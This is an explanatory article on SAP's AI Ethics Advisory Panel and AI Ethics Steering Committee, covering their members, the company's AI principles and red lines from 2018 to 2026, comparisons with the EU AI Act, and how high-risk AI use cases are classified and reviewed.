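# SAP's AI Ethics Advisory Panel and AI Ethics Steering Committee

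## What did SAP set up in 2018, and who has sat on the two bodies?

SAP, a software company based in Walldorf, Germany, created the AI Ethics Advisory Panel and the AI Ethics Steering Committee in 2018 to guide its use of artificial intelligence (AI). The panel is made up of outside advisers, most of them academics. The committee is made up of senior SAP managers, who review planned applications of AI and oversee the company's AI policy. SAP presented both bodies that September, together with seven principles for AI, and both still exist.

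According to SAP (2024), five IBM colleagues founded the company in 1972 and launched a financial accounting system a year later. Other organisations now use its software to run their finance, personnel, purchasing and supply chains. In 2018 SAP said it had more than 400,000 customers and claimed that its technology touched 77 percent of the world's transaction revenue. It used the same figures to explain why it needed ethical guidelines in the OECD's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, where it argued that software with that reach affects billions of people a day.

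Most of those people, such as job applicants and employees on a payroll system, never chose the software. In an undated article for the trade publication SAPinsider, Guido Wagner, a development architect at SAP, gave the standard example of a hiring app that has learned almost entirely from men's profiles and so counts against anyone who does not fit that profile. On the business side, Wagner worried about managers acting on a neural network's predictions when nobody can reconstruct how it reached them. SAP (2023) later listed employment and personnel software among the high-risk fields for generative AI, alongside law enforcement and healthcare.

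### The founding

SAP founded the steering committee before the advisory panel. According to Wagner, it did so in the summer of 2018 and drew up the seven principles as part of the same effort. In the published principles, SAP said the committee had nine members, "senior leaders from across the organization", but did not name them.

The members' functions have to be pieced together from three accounts. Wagner mentioned the heads of design, machine learning, legal, data protection and sustainability. SAP's press release listed executives from development, strategy and human resources, and the technology news site The Register added digital government. That makes nine functions, which matches the number SAP gave. The match may be a coincidence, because Wagner's list could date from a year or more later, and "development" and "machine learning" could describe the same person. One former member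 known by name is Sebastian Wieczorek, who belonged to SAP's first AI unit in 2014 and, according to the company's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, served on the committee at some point.

SAP announced its ethics code for AI on Tuesday, 18 September 2018. *SAP issues ethics code for artificial intelligence* (2018), an AFP report published by Saudi Gazette, noted that day that Google and Microsoft had already published their own AI principles. The German government had convened a Data Ethics Commission that month. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, issued a statement the same day as SAP's announcement, asking companies to consult employee representatives early, before introducing AI.

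According to the press release, which TelecomTV's *SAP becomes first European tech company to create ethics advisory panel* reproduces in full, the panel of outsiders would "ensure the adoption of the principles" and develop them further with the steering committee. Read literally, this makes a handful of part-time advisers responsible for whether SAP follows its own rules, and the release did not explain how they could do that.

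The text of the principles gives the panel a more modest role. It describes the panel as one of the safeguards of the company's integrity and as a partner in debates about the technology's wider social effects. The steering committee advises SAP's teams on how the principles affect a particular use of AI. Some reporters confused the two bodies. The Register, for example, wrote that the panel would advise on specific use cases, which SAP's text assigned to the committee.

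Later descriptions of the panel dropped the word "ensure". In slides from SAP (2021), the panel's members "advise SAP on the development and operationalization" of the principles, and in Wagner's article the panel only supports the committee. The stronger wording of September 2018 was probably press-release language.

### The outside advisers

SAP announced five panel members and promised more in the following months:

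- Peter Dabrock, professor of systematic theology, with a focus on ethics, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.
- Henning Kagermann, chairman of the board of trustees of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering.
- Susan Liautaud, lecturer in public policy and law at Stanford University and head of a consultancy that bears her name.
- Helen Nissenbaum, professor of information science at Cornell Tech.
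- Nicholas Wright, a consultant at the firm Intelligent Biology, with affiliations to a centre for clinical bioethics at Georgetown University and to the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience at University College London.

The release left out that Kagermann had run SAP. According to the Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Henning Kagermann*, he joined SAP's Executive Board in 1991, became co-chief executive with the co-founder Hasso Plattner in 1998, and was chief executive from 2003 to 2009. acatech's *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues* (2018) confirms the 2003 and 2009 dates. It also reports that when Kagermann handed over the academy's presidency in May 2018, four months before the panel's launch, a serving member of SAP's Executive Board was there to thank him for their years together at the company.

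Most people in German business circles would have known about Kagermann's past at SAP. But a customer in another country who read the list would have taken him for an academy official with no stake in the firm. Kagermann, one of the five original outside advisers, was external in the sense that he had left SAP nine years earlier. But he had spent eighteen years on its board, and SAP should have said so. SAP also did not disclose in the release how it had chosen the members, whether it paid them or how long they would serve.

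The Register's *SAP claims to be first Euro biz to get seriously ethical* (2018) opened with the corruption allegations SAP then faced in South Africa and noted that nobody on the panel had a background in AI. The article acknowledged that several members had solid credentials in information technology and explained that the internal committee would provide the AI expertise.

The main difficulty with that arrangement is that the panel would depend on SAP's engineers to answer technical questions about their own work. A theologian or a lawyer can judge well whether a hiring tool should exist and what an applicant deserves to know about it, but would need the engineers' help to judge whether the tool had been tested adequately for bias.

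Computable (2018), a Dutch-language trade publication, raised the same doubt about complex applications. It reported that SAP had deliberately picked people who deal with the social and business sides of technology, but noted that the panel included no consumer organisations or privacy advocates. At an SAP event in the Dutch town of Nieuwegein on 2 October, journalists suggested to the company that the exercise was marketing. Marc Teerlink, who was responsible worldwide for SAP Leonardo, the brand under which SAP then sold machine learning, replied that the steps followed from SAP's core values.

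SAP's report on the panel's 2023 meeting in Walldorf named three of the original five members, Dabrock (who attended remotely), Liautaud and Wright, and two newcomers, Paul Twomey and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. Twomey, from Australia, was a founding figure of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Ruttkamp-Bloem heads the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria in South Africa and chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, on which SAP later based its own policy. She referred in an interview to the panel's discussions of the year before, so she may well have joined by 2022.

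SAP named five panelists in 2023, but not Kagermann or Nissenbaum. It wrote that the panelists "included" the five, so it is unclear whether the other two had resigned or just could not attend.

The newcomers partly answered the critics. Ruttkamp-Bloem specialised in AI ethics, which nobody on the first list did, and Twomey had run a technical institution that many countries share. But of the seven people SAP has named over the years, none had the title of AI researcher, and none represented consumers, a trade union or a works council. The lack of anyone to speak for employees is the more surprising gap, because SAP's products help other firms manage their employees.

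In March and August 2026, SAP's *Responsible AI* page listed every member of the steering committee by name and job title. It mentioned the panel only in passing and named none of its members. The most recent names available for the panel are from 2023.

### The managers on the steering committee

The committee had eleven members in March 2026. By August SAP had added a twelfth, Rashmi Verma.

| Member | Post at SAP |
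|---|---|
| Arin Bhowmick | Chief Design Officer |
| Jan Bungert | Chief Revenue Officer for SAP Business AI |
| Mathias Cellarius | Data Protection Officer, head of data protection and privacy |
| Wolfgang Dierker | Head of global government affairs |
| Claus Holzknecht | Head of the Customer Data Office |
| Matthias Medert | Global head of sustainability |
| Rico Modess | Chief Audit Executive and Chief Risk Officer |
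| Sarah Schmidt | Head of the corporate strategy group |
| Freek Staehr | Head of global legal, commercial and operations |
| Walter Sun | Global head of AI |
| Wiebke Thelo | Global head of quality management |
| Rashmi Verma (new by August 2026) | Chief Inclusion & Social Impact Officer |

Between the two dates Dierker's title also lost the letters "CSR", for corporate social responsibility. Verma's post may have absorbed that work.

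Design, AI, legal, data protection, sustainability and strategy were represented in 2018 and still have seats. Audit and risk, quality management, customer data and sales also have seats now, but do not appear in any of the early descriptions. Human resources, which the 2018 release mentioned, has no seat under that name, although Verma's field is close to it.

The steering committee decides difficult cases, so its mix of members matters. Bungert is responsible for bringing in revenue from SAP's AI products and Sun leads the company's AI work, so both have reasons to want a product released. Cellarius, Modess and Thelo hold posts whose purpose is to find problems. Members like Bungert and Sun bring knowledge of the products that the others might lack, but a committee made up only of such members would be useless as a check. Decisions are negotiated among departments, and every member works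 for SAP. None of the twelve titles indicates a seat on the Executive Board.

### Who wrote the principles, and was SAP first?

Sources disagree about who wrote SAP's principles. The published text says that a "specially formed ethics steering committee", which consisted of nine managers, formulated them. An AFP report in the Saudi Gazette instead credited a group that included engineers, theologians, political scientists and bioethicists.

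No description of the committee mentions a theologian. The panel included Dabrock, a theologian, and Wright, who had a link to a bioethics centre, so the most likely explanation is that AFP's reporter mistook the panel for the drafters. The committee may also have consulted some of the future panelists over the summer, or the drafting may have gone through the "diverse expert group" inside SAP that, by Wagner's account, supports the committee. The release favours SAP's version because it gave the panel the task of developing the principles *further*, which makes most sense if they already existed when the panel began its work. In that case, the outsiders on the panel would have started with a text written by managers.

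SAP also claimed to be the first European technology company to create such a panel. Most outlets attributed the claim to SAP without comment. TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018) cut it from the opening sentence of the release and added a note that the editors did not vouch for the vendor's statements.

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, has a strong case for having been first. According to King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, it appointed a panel of outside reviewers when it launched its health division in February 2016. The nine reviewers published annual reports. In the second, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called the arrangement very unusual for a commercial company and said it knew of only one like it, the Guardian Council of Yoti, a British digital-identity firm.

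In October 2017, almost a year before SAP's announcement, DeepMind opened an ethics research unit. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) described a group of independent Fellows who would advise the unit and had helped write its principles. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) listed six Fellows, including Nick Bostrom of Oxford, the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Edward Felten.

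SAP could argue that neither body was quite the same as its own panel. The health reviewers oversaw one division, whose main product, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk, did not yet use AI, although the division's research on eye scans, tumours and mammograms did. The Fellows advised a research unit and had no stated role in reviewing products. The only argument that covers both bodies is that DeepMind had an American parent and so was not a European company, but that concerns ownership and has little to do with ethics panels.

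SAP seems to have recognized, at least some of the time, that its claim to be first was weak. Its 2023 report called it the first "major" European tech company with an AI ethics panel, which the DeepMind and Yoti examples do not obviously refute. Yet an SAP training page that also covers the 2024 policy changes still describes SAP as the first European tech company to publish AI ethics principles and form a panel, without the word "major".

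## What do SAP's AI ethics rules require, and how have they changed?

SAP's first AI rules, the seven principles of 2018, contained no outright bans. In January 2022 SAP followed them with a binding policy, which it revised in 2024 and again in June 2026. The current policy has ten principles in place of the seven, and a list of "red lines", purposes for which nobody at SAP may develop, sell or use AI.

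### The seven principles of 2018

At the web address where it once published the seven principles, SAP now offers the newer ten under the old title. The trade site IT Supply Chain kept a copy of the original text, in which SAP made these commitments:

1. "We are driven by our values": SAP will follow its own human rights statement, the UN's principles on business and human rights, and the law. It will "endeavor to prevent" inappropriate uses of its technology.
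2. "We design for people": SAP will try to build inclusive software that adds to people's abilities, and will design it closely with users.
3. "We enable businesses beyond bias": Technical teams must understand the business problem and the quality of data it demands. SAP will seek more diverse teams and investigate technical ways to reduce bias.
4. "We strive for transparency and integrity in all that we do": SAP will tell customers what a system is for, what data goes into it and where its limits lie, and will give them means to control it.
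5. "We uphold quality and safety standards": SAP will test AI software under real-world conditions.
6. "We place data protection and privacy at our core": SAP will explain how, why, where and when it uses customer data and anonymised user data.
7. "We engage with the wider societal challenges of AI": SAP will join public debates about jobs, social effects and the ethics of AI.

An outsider could check very few of these. SAP had also not settled which applications of AI should be permissible, which the seventh principle listed as a question for debate. If an engineer had been asked in 2018 to build face recognition for a police force, the principles would not have settled whether to do it, and the engineer could only have consulted the steering committee. SAP wrote that it was still developing operational guidelines.

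### The duties of 2022

Version 1.0 of SAP's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022) took effect on 1 January 2022. In it, SAP argued that it needed clear rules of its own because AI had spread faster than governments could give guidance. Most of the policy's requirements concerned human oversight, bias and transparency.

The oversight rules required a human to set the system's goal and the team to define in advance how much the system could decide alone. Systems whose decisions might directly affect people needed human oversight, and SAP offered three models for it. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation. A "human in command" oversees the system's overall activity and can decide not to use it.

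Developers had to test for bias during development and use, and to train systems on data that was as inclusive as possible. SAP ruled out intentionally unfair outputs. It also promised to try to detect unintended bias, such as the hiring app's preference for men in Wagner's example, and to take measures against it.

The transparency duties were the most concrete. Teams had to document their data and algorithms. If a system profiled someone or made an automated decision about them, that person could ask for an explanation that would let them challenge the outcome. Chatbots had to identify themselves as AI and could not encourage users to grow attached to them. SAP adopted this rule almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

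SAP softened many of the duties with phrases such as "where feasible" and "wherever possible", and introduced even its flat prohibitions as points that employees "need to consider". This wording left product teams plenty of room to argue. The policy was still much firmer than the principles, because a system could not go ahead in its current form if nobody could find an ethically acceptable compromise.

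### Ten principles from UNESCO

For the 2024 revision, SAP drew on the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture. UNESCO's member states adopted it on 23 November 2021, less than six weeks before SAP's first policy took effect, so it probably came too late to shape that policy. All 193 states voted for the non-binding text, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

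SAP took over the names of the principles almost word for word. A training lesson by SAP explains what each one means at the company:

1. Proportionality and Do No Harm: systems should respect human rights and carry no needless risk.
2. Safety and Security: teams test and monitor systems and give them a fallback in case they fail.
3. Fairness and Non-Discrimination: SAP checks for bias, and users can challenge unfair results.
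4. Sustainability: AI development has to fit SAP's net-zero target for 2030.
5. Right to Privacy and Data Protection: SAP follows privacy law and masks or anonymises data.
6. Human Oversight and Determination: people stay in control, through the same three models as in 2022.
7. Transparency and Explainability: SAP documents its systems and labels AI in the user interface.
8. Responsibility and Accountability: people answer for what a system does.
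9. Awareness and Literacy: SAP offers free courses and events.
10. Multi-Stakeholder and Adaptive Governance and Collaboration: SAP works on standards with academics, regulators and partners.

According to SAP's announcement of the matching handbook, AI development teams work with the first seven principles, and the last three are governance requirements. Sustainability and literacy had no principles of their own in 2018. None of the ten titles mentions work, although in 2018 SAP promised to discuss retraining, social safety nets and economic redistribution. That year its chief financial officer, Luka Mucic, acknowledged in an interview reported by Saudi Gazette that some people's jobs would disappear.

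SAP kept at least some of the old duties under the new headings. *SAP's AI ethics*, a blog post by SAP partner EPI-USE Labs, quotes the 2024 rule that the rights of affected individuals "shall exceed those of AI systems". The 2022 policy had nearly the same sentence.

The bigger change in 2024 was to the rules' scope. Version 1.0 applied to employees involved in developing, deploying or selling SAP's own AI. According to E3 Magazine's *SAP's New AI Ethics Policy* (2024), the revision extended the rules to all employees, to generative AI and to selected systems from partners and other companies. Vikram Nagendra, a director of sustainability at SAP, told the magazine that almost all employees now dealt with AI as developers or users.

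EPI-USE Labs dated the revision to 1 August, while an article written in SAP's voice in Technology Magazine (2025) dated it to September. SAP may have adopted the text in one month and publicised it in the next.

### Version 3.0

SAP (2026) put version 3.0 into force on 15 June 2026. It kept the ten principles but shortened the name of the first to "Proportionality". It also named four further influences:

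- the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency;
- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI;
- the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

SAP wrote only that it had considered input from these texts, so it is hard to tell which text each clause came from. Some of the new requirements read like a technical standard. AI systems must keep logs, and teams must monitor them throughout their life to catch "drift", a gradual change in how a system behaves. SAP also holds ISO 42001 certification for its AI governance and main AI products. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so the certificate is weak evidence about whether any particular product treats people fairly.

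SAP's reasons for having a policy also changed. In 2022 it wanted to fill a gap that lawmakers had left. By 2026 it described the policy as going further than the law, and said ethical AI speeds up adoption and gives the company a competitive advantage.

### The red lines

Version 1.0 contained most of today's bans, but they were scattered through its passages on bias and society and were not called "red lines". In August 2023, the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023) sorted them into three groups: personal freedom, society and the environment. A team whose use case fell into any group had to stop work immediately, while high-risk use cases could continue once the steering committee had assessed them.

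| Purpose | Version 1.0 (2022) | Version 3.0 (2026) | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance that targets people | Ban only where the purpose was to disregard or abuse human rights | Ban whatever the purpose, with emotion recognition named | Wider |
| Social scoring | No ban | Ban | New |
| Deception and unfair manipulation | Ban in public forums, media and similar settings | Ban in any setting | Wider |
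| Undoing the anonymisation of data | Ban where it might identify people | Ban without that condition | Slightly wider |
| Undermining debate and elections | Ban covering "human debate" and "democratic electoral systems" | Ban covering "public debates" and any electoral system or process | Wider on elections, narrower on debate |
| Discrimination | Ban | Ban, with a reference to SAP's code of conduct | Little change |
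| Harm to users and others affected | Ban on intentional harm | Ban on systems designed to harm | Little change |
| Environmental damage | "Minimum to no explicit damage" | No red line | Narrower |

The change to the surveillance rule is the most important one for a company that sells personnel software. If an employer wanted to track each warehouse worker's movements to speed up the work, a product team could have argued under the 2022 wording that the employer did not intend to abuse anyone's rights. Version 3.0 removes that defence, though the team could still dispute whether the tracking is surveillance that targets individuals.

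SAP names emotion recognition only as a form of biometric surveillance, so it has not banned the technology outright. For example, software that detects frustration in a caller's voice and passes the call to a person might be acceptable.

Lombana Diaz and colleagues still included the human-rights condition in August 2023, so SAP dropped it in either 2024 or 2026. EPI-USE Labs described the 2024 ban as covering surveillance systems that target individuals and did not mention motive. This suggests that SAP dropped the condition in 2024, but the evidence is a single paraphrased sentence. Neither EPI-USE Labs nor SAP's own summaries of the 2024 rules mention emotion recognition, which SAP could have added in either revision.

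The ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour or character, is older than June 2026. SAP's training lesson lists it as a red line under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm", a name SAP dropped in version 3.0. SAP probably adopted the ban with the UNESCO principles in 2024, because Computer Weekly listed social scoring among the subjects the UNESCO text covers.

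SAP weakened the environmental red line and then removed it. The 2022 wording called for "minimum to no explicit damage", and SAP's 2024 summary mentioned only "intentional damage". Version 3.0 has red lines only for personal freedom and society. Sustainability is still one of the ten principles, but damage to the environment no longer automatically stops a project. The change may make little practical difference, because few business applications are designed to harm the environment, and SAP could hardly have enforced the 2022 wording strictly when training and running AI consumes electricity.

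### How the red lines compare with EU law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. Hogan Lovells' *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) lists eight, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the inference of emotions at work or in education. SAP says on its responsible AI page that it has already implemented the article.

SAP's ban on social scoring goes further than the EU AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act bans social scoring only when it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context. SAP forbids the moral assessment itself, even if it harms no one.

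SAP's rules on manipulation overlap only partly with the law. The law applies only when a system significantly changes people's behaviour and creates a danger of significant damage, and SAP sets neither condition. But the law also covers systems that have this effect unintentionally, while SAP's red line covers only systems meant to deceive or unfairly manipulate people.

Emotion recognition is similar. The law bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, while SAP's ban isn't limited to particular settings. But SAP bans it only as a means of surveillance, and the law bans it at work even when it isn't used for surveillance. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger, which both rules would forbid.

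SAP's red lines on elections and on undoing anonymisation have no direct counterpart among the eight practices. SAP does not name predictive policing or the mass collection of face images from the internet, although its surveillance ban might cover some cases, and it has to obey the law on both anyway. A red line that restates European law still has some value, because SAP's policy applies to its staff worldwide.

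### Who has to follow the rules

Version 3.0 of the policy binds all employees of the SAP group. It covers AI that SAP develops and suppliers' AI that SAP builds into its products, resells or uses internally. SAP only recommends the policy to most of the partners it considers relevant, but they must follow a separate code of conduct. Partners that SAP endorses, and those whose products it sells as extensions of its own, must comply with the policy and go through SAP's ethics assessment. Suppliers have their own code of conduct. Since May 2026, additional terms (SAP 2026) also apply whenever suppliers provide AI or use it in their work for SAP.

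The policy does not bind customers. SAP promises "reasonable efforts" to deliver systems that meet its principles, but makes customers "solely responsible" for using them lawfully and for their intended purpose. In 2022 it explained that customers own and manage their data, so SAP may know little about how they use its products. That is a fair point about software that each customer sets up for itself, but SAP designs the products, and a job applicant screened by one of them has usually agreed to nothing with SAP. The applicant can at least report a concern anonymously through the SpeakOut tool, according to Lombana Diaz and Welsch in the May 2026 edition of the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook*.

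The 2022 policy also reserved SAP's right to act against customers who violated its principles. The corresponding passage of version 3.0 has no such clause and instead refers to SAP's contract terms for AI. The May 2024 version of those terms (SAP, 2024) forbids customers to break the law, impersonate people or track them without consent, and allows SAP to suspend their access if they do. Customers must check the system's output before relying on it and accept that it may be biased or wrong. SAP's promise to cover certain legal claims excludes that output.

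These terms are looser than the red lines. They do not mention social scoring or emotion recognition, and they allow tracking with consent, though an employee may find it hard to refuse. SAP's own staff are not allowed to build a product for social scoring. But in a country with no law against it, a customer could perhaps use a general-purpose SAP tool for it, unless the product's documentation ruled it out.

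## How does the steering committee decide on an AI product?

The steering committee reviews only some of SAP's AI. A team that wants to build an AI feature must first complete an ethics assessment. If the feature counts as "high-risk", the committee must review the plan before work continues. SAP calls each plan a "use case", meaning one specific application of AI, so a large product can contain several.

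SAP introduced this screening in stages. In 2022, use cases reached the committee mainly because an employee had doubts about them. By August 2023, teams had to classify every use case.

### The 2022 route to the committee and beyond

SAP set out the original process in version 1.0 of its policy. An employee who thought a use case might breach the policy, or who doubted whether SAP should pursue it, first had to ask their "L1 unit", which appears to mean a top-level business unit. If the unit could not decide, the employee emailed a description to the AI Ethics Office. The office convened the steering committee, which assessed the use case in its intended setting and advised the employee.

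A system that relies on people having doubts will miss problems that nobody notices. The engineers behind Wagner's hiring app, for example, might not have noticed its preference for men. SAP's partial remedy was an "impact assessment list". It planned to check use cases against this list before sending "selected" ones to the committee, but it did not explain in the policy who would select them or on what grounds.

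The committee was formally part of the Sustainability Council, a group of senior leaders from every area of the Executive Board and from some business units. In 2018 SAP had asked this council to act as its internal "Ethics Advisory Board", a title that is easy to confuse with the external panel's. A case could move above the committee for three reasons:

- **No decision:** If the committee could not make up its mind, the council could settle the case in "final arbitration".
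- **A dispute with a business unit:** If the unit and the committee could not resolve a conflict over the committee's guidance, the committee prepared the case and a recommendation for the council.
- **Consequences for the whole company:** The committee or the council could pass its recommendation to the Executive Board, which had the power to allow or prohibit the use case.

According to slides from 2021, SAP had settled on the order of office, committee and council before the policy took effect.

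An employee who thought a team was ignoring the policy, and who got no satisfactory answer, could report this anonymously through SAP's whistleblower process. The report then went to the steering committee, which made sense for complaints about a product team but was poorly suited to complaints about the committee's own decisions.

SAP may have changed this route since. The current rules are in chapter 5 of version 3.0 of the policy, which has sections on governance bodies, the impact assessment, and "Feedback, Incident Management, and Corrective Measures". Outside the policy, the latest summary of the bodies is probably an undated SAP course page from 2024 or later. It lists the Executive Board, the steering committee, the advisory panel and the AI Ethics Office, but not the Sustainability Council. The council may have lost its role in AI ethics, or SAP may just have kept the list short.

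The AI Ethics Office does much of the daily work. In 2022 it belonged to the Chief Sustainability Officer's team. In November 2024, two of its governance specialists still reported to that officer, Daniel Schmid, while Bettina Laugwitz, who led AI ethics on the technical side, worked in the product engineering team for business AI (SAP, 2024). Having some ethics experts in product engineering makes it easier to get ethical requirements into software early, but it also means they help to assess their own unit's products.

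### How SAP classifies use cases

In the August 2023 handbook, Lombana Diaz and colleagues instructed every team with an AI use case to fill in a risk classification form. The answers led to one of three results:

- **Red line:** SAP forbids the purpose, and the team must stop.
- **Standard:** The team assesses its own compliance with the policy and carries on.
- **High-risk:** The steering committee must assess the use case before the team can develop, deploy or sell it any further.

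SAP based its high-risk criteria on the kinds of AI that had harmed people in the past, and gave Amazon's discriminatory recruiting tool as an example. In 2023 there were five:

1. **Personal data:** The system uses information about identifiable people, either in training or in operation. Anonymised data does not count.
2. **Sensitive personal data:** This includes religion, sexual orientation, and biometric data such as face images and voices.
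3. **Automated decisions:** The system makes decisions wholly or partly by itself. SAP exempted recommender systems.
4. **Possible harm:** The system could damage people's health or safety, or restrict their fundamental rights.
5. **Sensitive fields:** Among these are employment, healthcare, law enforcement, migration, critical infrastructure, public services and democratic processes.

In its summary of the 2024 handbook, SAP kept the five criteria and stated that meeting any one of them was enough to make a use case high-risk. It also extended the criterion on harm to cover financial damage and groups of people. The EU AI Act defines "high-risk" separately, so a use case can be high-risk for SAP without being high-risk in law.

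The criterion on personal data is very broad for SAP, whose payroll, expenses and sales software is full of people's names. A tool that flags unusual expense claims would be high-risk because each claim belongs to an employee. SAP is right to make the criterion this broad, since unfair treatment often starts in dull administrative software. But a dozen senior managers with other jobs can hardly study every such tool in depth, so they must rely heavily on what the staff prepare. Sebastian Wieczorek, who led AI Ethics at SAP, told the company's news site that experts, for example from his team, accompany each high-risk review from start to finish.

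The criterion on automated decisions is harder to apply. Its 2023 wording could cover a machine that rejects scratched metal parts, although this affects nobody's rights. In SAP's article, Wieczorek described the criterion more narrowly, as covering automated decisions that affect people, which seems more sensible.

In 2023, SAP apparently treated every generative AI use case as high-risk, whatever its purpose. The flowchart in that year's handbook included a separate question, alongside the high-risk criteria, about whether the use case was generative. SAP's 2024 summary covers generative AI but does not list it as a criterion, so SAP seems to have dropped the rule that year. If so, a tool that drafts product descriptions without using personal data would no longer need the committee's review.

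The system depends on teams describing their plans accurately. By 2024, SAP's AI ethics staff checked the cases that teams had marked as high-risk, and the committee took those that the staff agreed were high-risk. SAP described no such check for cases marked as standard, although marking a risky tool as standard is the more dangerous mistake. The AI Ethics Office may well catch some of these mistakes, because it is in charge of the assessment that every use case has to go through, but it is unclear how carefully it reads the forms for products that seem harmless.

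SAP has since kept the universal assessment. In the May 2026 handbook, Lombana Diaz and Welsch wrote that every use case must undergo an "AI Use Case Impact Assessment" at the start of development. A month later, SAP (2026) tied the assessment to its principle of proportionality, under which an AI system must not exceed what is necessary for its purpose.

### An illustration: ranking job applicants

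The 2023 handbook follows an imaginary team at SAP SuccessFactors, SAP's personnel software, as it automates an unspecified business process. In the example below, the team wants to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks candidates for a recruiter. The stages come from the handbook, but the tool and the committee's requests are invented.

Before building a prototype, the team discusses whether the idea crosses a red line. Ranking people by a moral judgement of their social media posts would, because version 3.0 forbids social scoring, but ranking them by their qualifications would not. The team then completes its risk assessment and sends it to the AI Ethics Office.

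The tool is clearly high-risk because it uses personal data, it is used in employment, and a bad ranking could keep someone from getting a job. It also meets the criterion on sensitive data if it analyses video interviews.

The tool would go to the committee even if the team argued that it only recommends candidates and so makes no automated decisions, because the other criteria already apply. In 2023, the exemption for recommender systems would have supported that argument. But a recruiter with 400 applications may open only the top 20, which in effect rejects the other 380.

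Under the rules in the handbook, the committee could ask the team to make several changes:

- **A different target for the model:** If the tool learns to predict whom managers hired in the past, it learns their prejudices too. The team could train it to check candidates against the written requirements of the job instead.
- **A test across groups:** The team could compare how often equally qualified women and men reach the top of the list. SAP requires a "fairness function" of this kind "where feasible".
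- **Real control for the recruiter:** The recruiter could see all the applicants, change the order and switch the ranking off.
- **Reasons for each ranking:** The tool could show which parts of an application raised or lowered its position. SAP's course material mentions SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a result.

Lombana Diaz and colleagues did not specify how large a gap between women and men would be acceptable. Welsch acknowledged in SAP's article on the 2024 handbook that fairness is hard to standardise and requires many case-by-case decisions. The committee's judgement matters more as a result, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results justify releasing the tool.

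After the review, the team follows the committee's instructions and discusses the plan with potential customers and users. It checks that its data is balanced and representative, then builds the explanations into the product, along with a way for users to report poor results. Once a customer starts using the tool, an engineer regularly checks it for bias. These checks are essential because a model that worked well on test data may behave differently with another employer's applicants.

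In the handbook's story, users' feedback a year after launch shows that the predictions are not accurate enough, and the team retrains the model with two new parameters. The team itself makes sure that the new version is free of bias, and the handbook does not mention another review by the committee. This is a weak point, because if one of the new parameters were gaps in employment, the ranking tool could start to count against people who had taken parental leave. In 2022 SAP promised that the committee would keep reviewing whether its decisions were still appropriate, but the committee could easily miss a change like this unless the team reported it.

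### Can the committee stop a product?

SAP's descriptions of the committee's power do not agree:

| Date | Source | What the committee does with a use case |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | SAP, policy 1.0 | Advises employees and gives "guidance/direction"; one passage refers to "deliberation and decision" |
| August 2023 | Lombana Diaz and colleagues, handbook | Assesses high-risk cases before work continues, and gives "instructions" |
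| 2024 | SAP, article on the new handbook | Reviews high-risk cases and recommends further action, if any |
| 2024 or later | SAP, course page | "Approves high-risk use cases" |

The review has been compulsory since at least 2023, but it is less clear what happens when a team disagrees with the result. SAP's article and its course page differ on whether the review produces a recommendation, which a team can decline, or an approval, which it needs before going ahead. The May 2026 handbook refers to "necessary approval processes" for high-risk cases, which suggests that approval is required. SAP also wrote on the course page that high-risk cases "may be escalated or stopped", but did not specify who stops them.

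Under the 2022 dispute procedure, a business unit could reject the committee's guidance, and the Sustainability Council could then hear the dispute. The policy barred use cases with no ethically acceptable compromise, but SAP did not specify who would decide when that was the case. Only the Executive Board had explicit power to prohibit a use case.

In 2022 the committee was therefore more like an adviser that teams had to consult than a body that could block a product, though it may have gained a veto since. In practice the difference may be small, because few product managers would want to ignore the company's heads of AI, legal affairs and data protection, who all sit on the committee. But that influence comes more from the members' jobs than from the committee's mandate, and it would do little to stop a product that the members themselves wanted to release.

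SAP wrote on another course page that the external advisory panel also reviews high-risk cases, but SAP doesn't mention this role in any of its more detailed accounts of the process.

### What outsiders can check

SAP's ISO 42001 certificate offers some outside assurance. To award one, an auditor checks whether a company has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects its failures. The auditor also checks a sample of records and might notice that a team had skipped its impact assessment.

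The certificate does not mean that the auditor tested the ranking tool for bias or agreed with the committee's decision to release it.

The May 2026 handbook cites reports that place SAP among the 12.4 percent of 2,972 companies with a policy to ensure human oversight of AI. SAP deserves credit for having such a policy when most companies do not, but the figure doesn't show what companies do with their policies.

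It would be more useful to know how many use cases the committee has reviewed, changed or stopped. SAP does not give these numbers in its 2022 policy, its 2023 handbook, its article on the 2024 handbook, or the web summary of its second sustainability statement under European reporting standards, though the summary lists "safeguarding ethical AI use" among SAP's aims. SAP's full integrated report, which covers its finances and sustainability each year, would be the natural place for them.

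SAP could probably produce the figures easily. The 2022 policy required the committee to send the Sustainability Council a written "bi-annual" progress report, and the AI Ethics Office receives the assessments. The number of stopped cases would be hard to interpret by itself, because a low figure could mean either that teams drop their worst ideas early or that the committee approves nearly everything. The number of products that changed after a review, with a few examples, would help distinguish these explanations.

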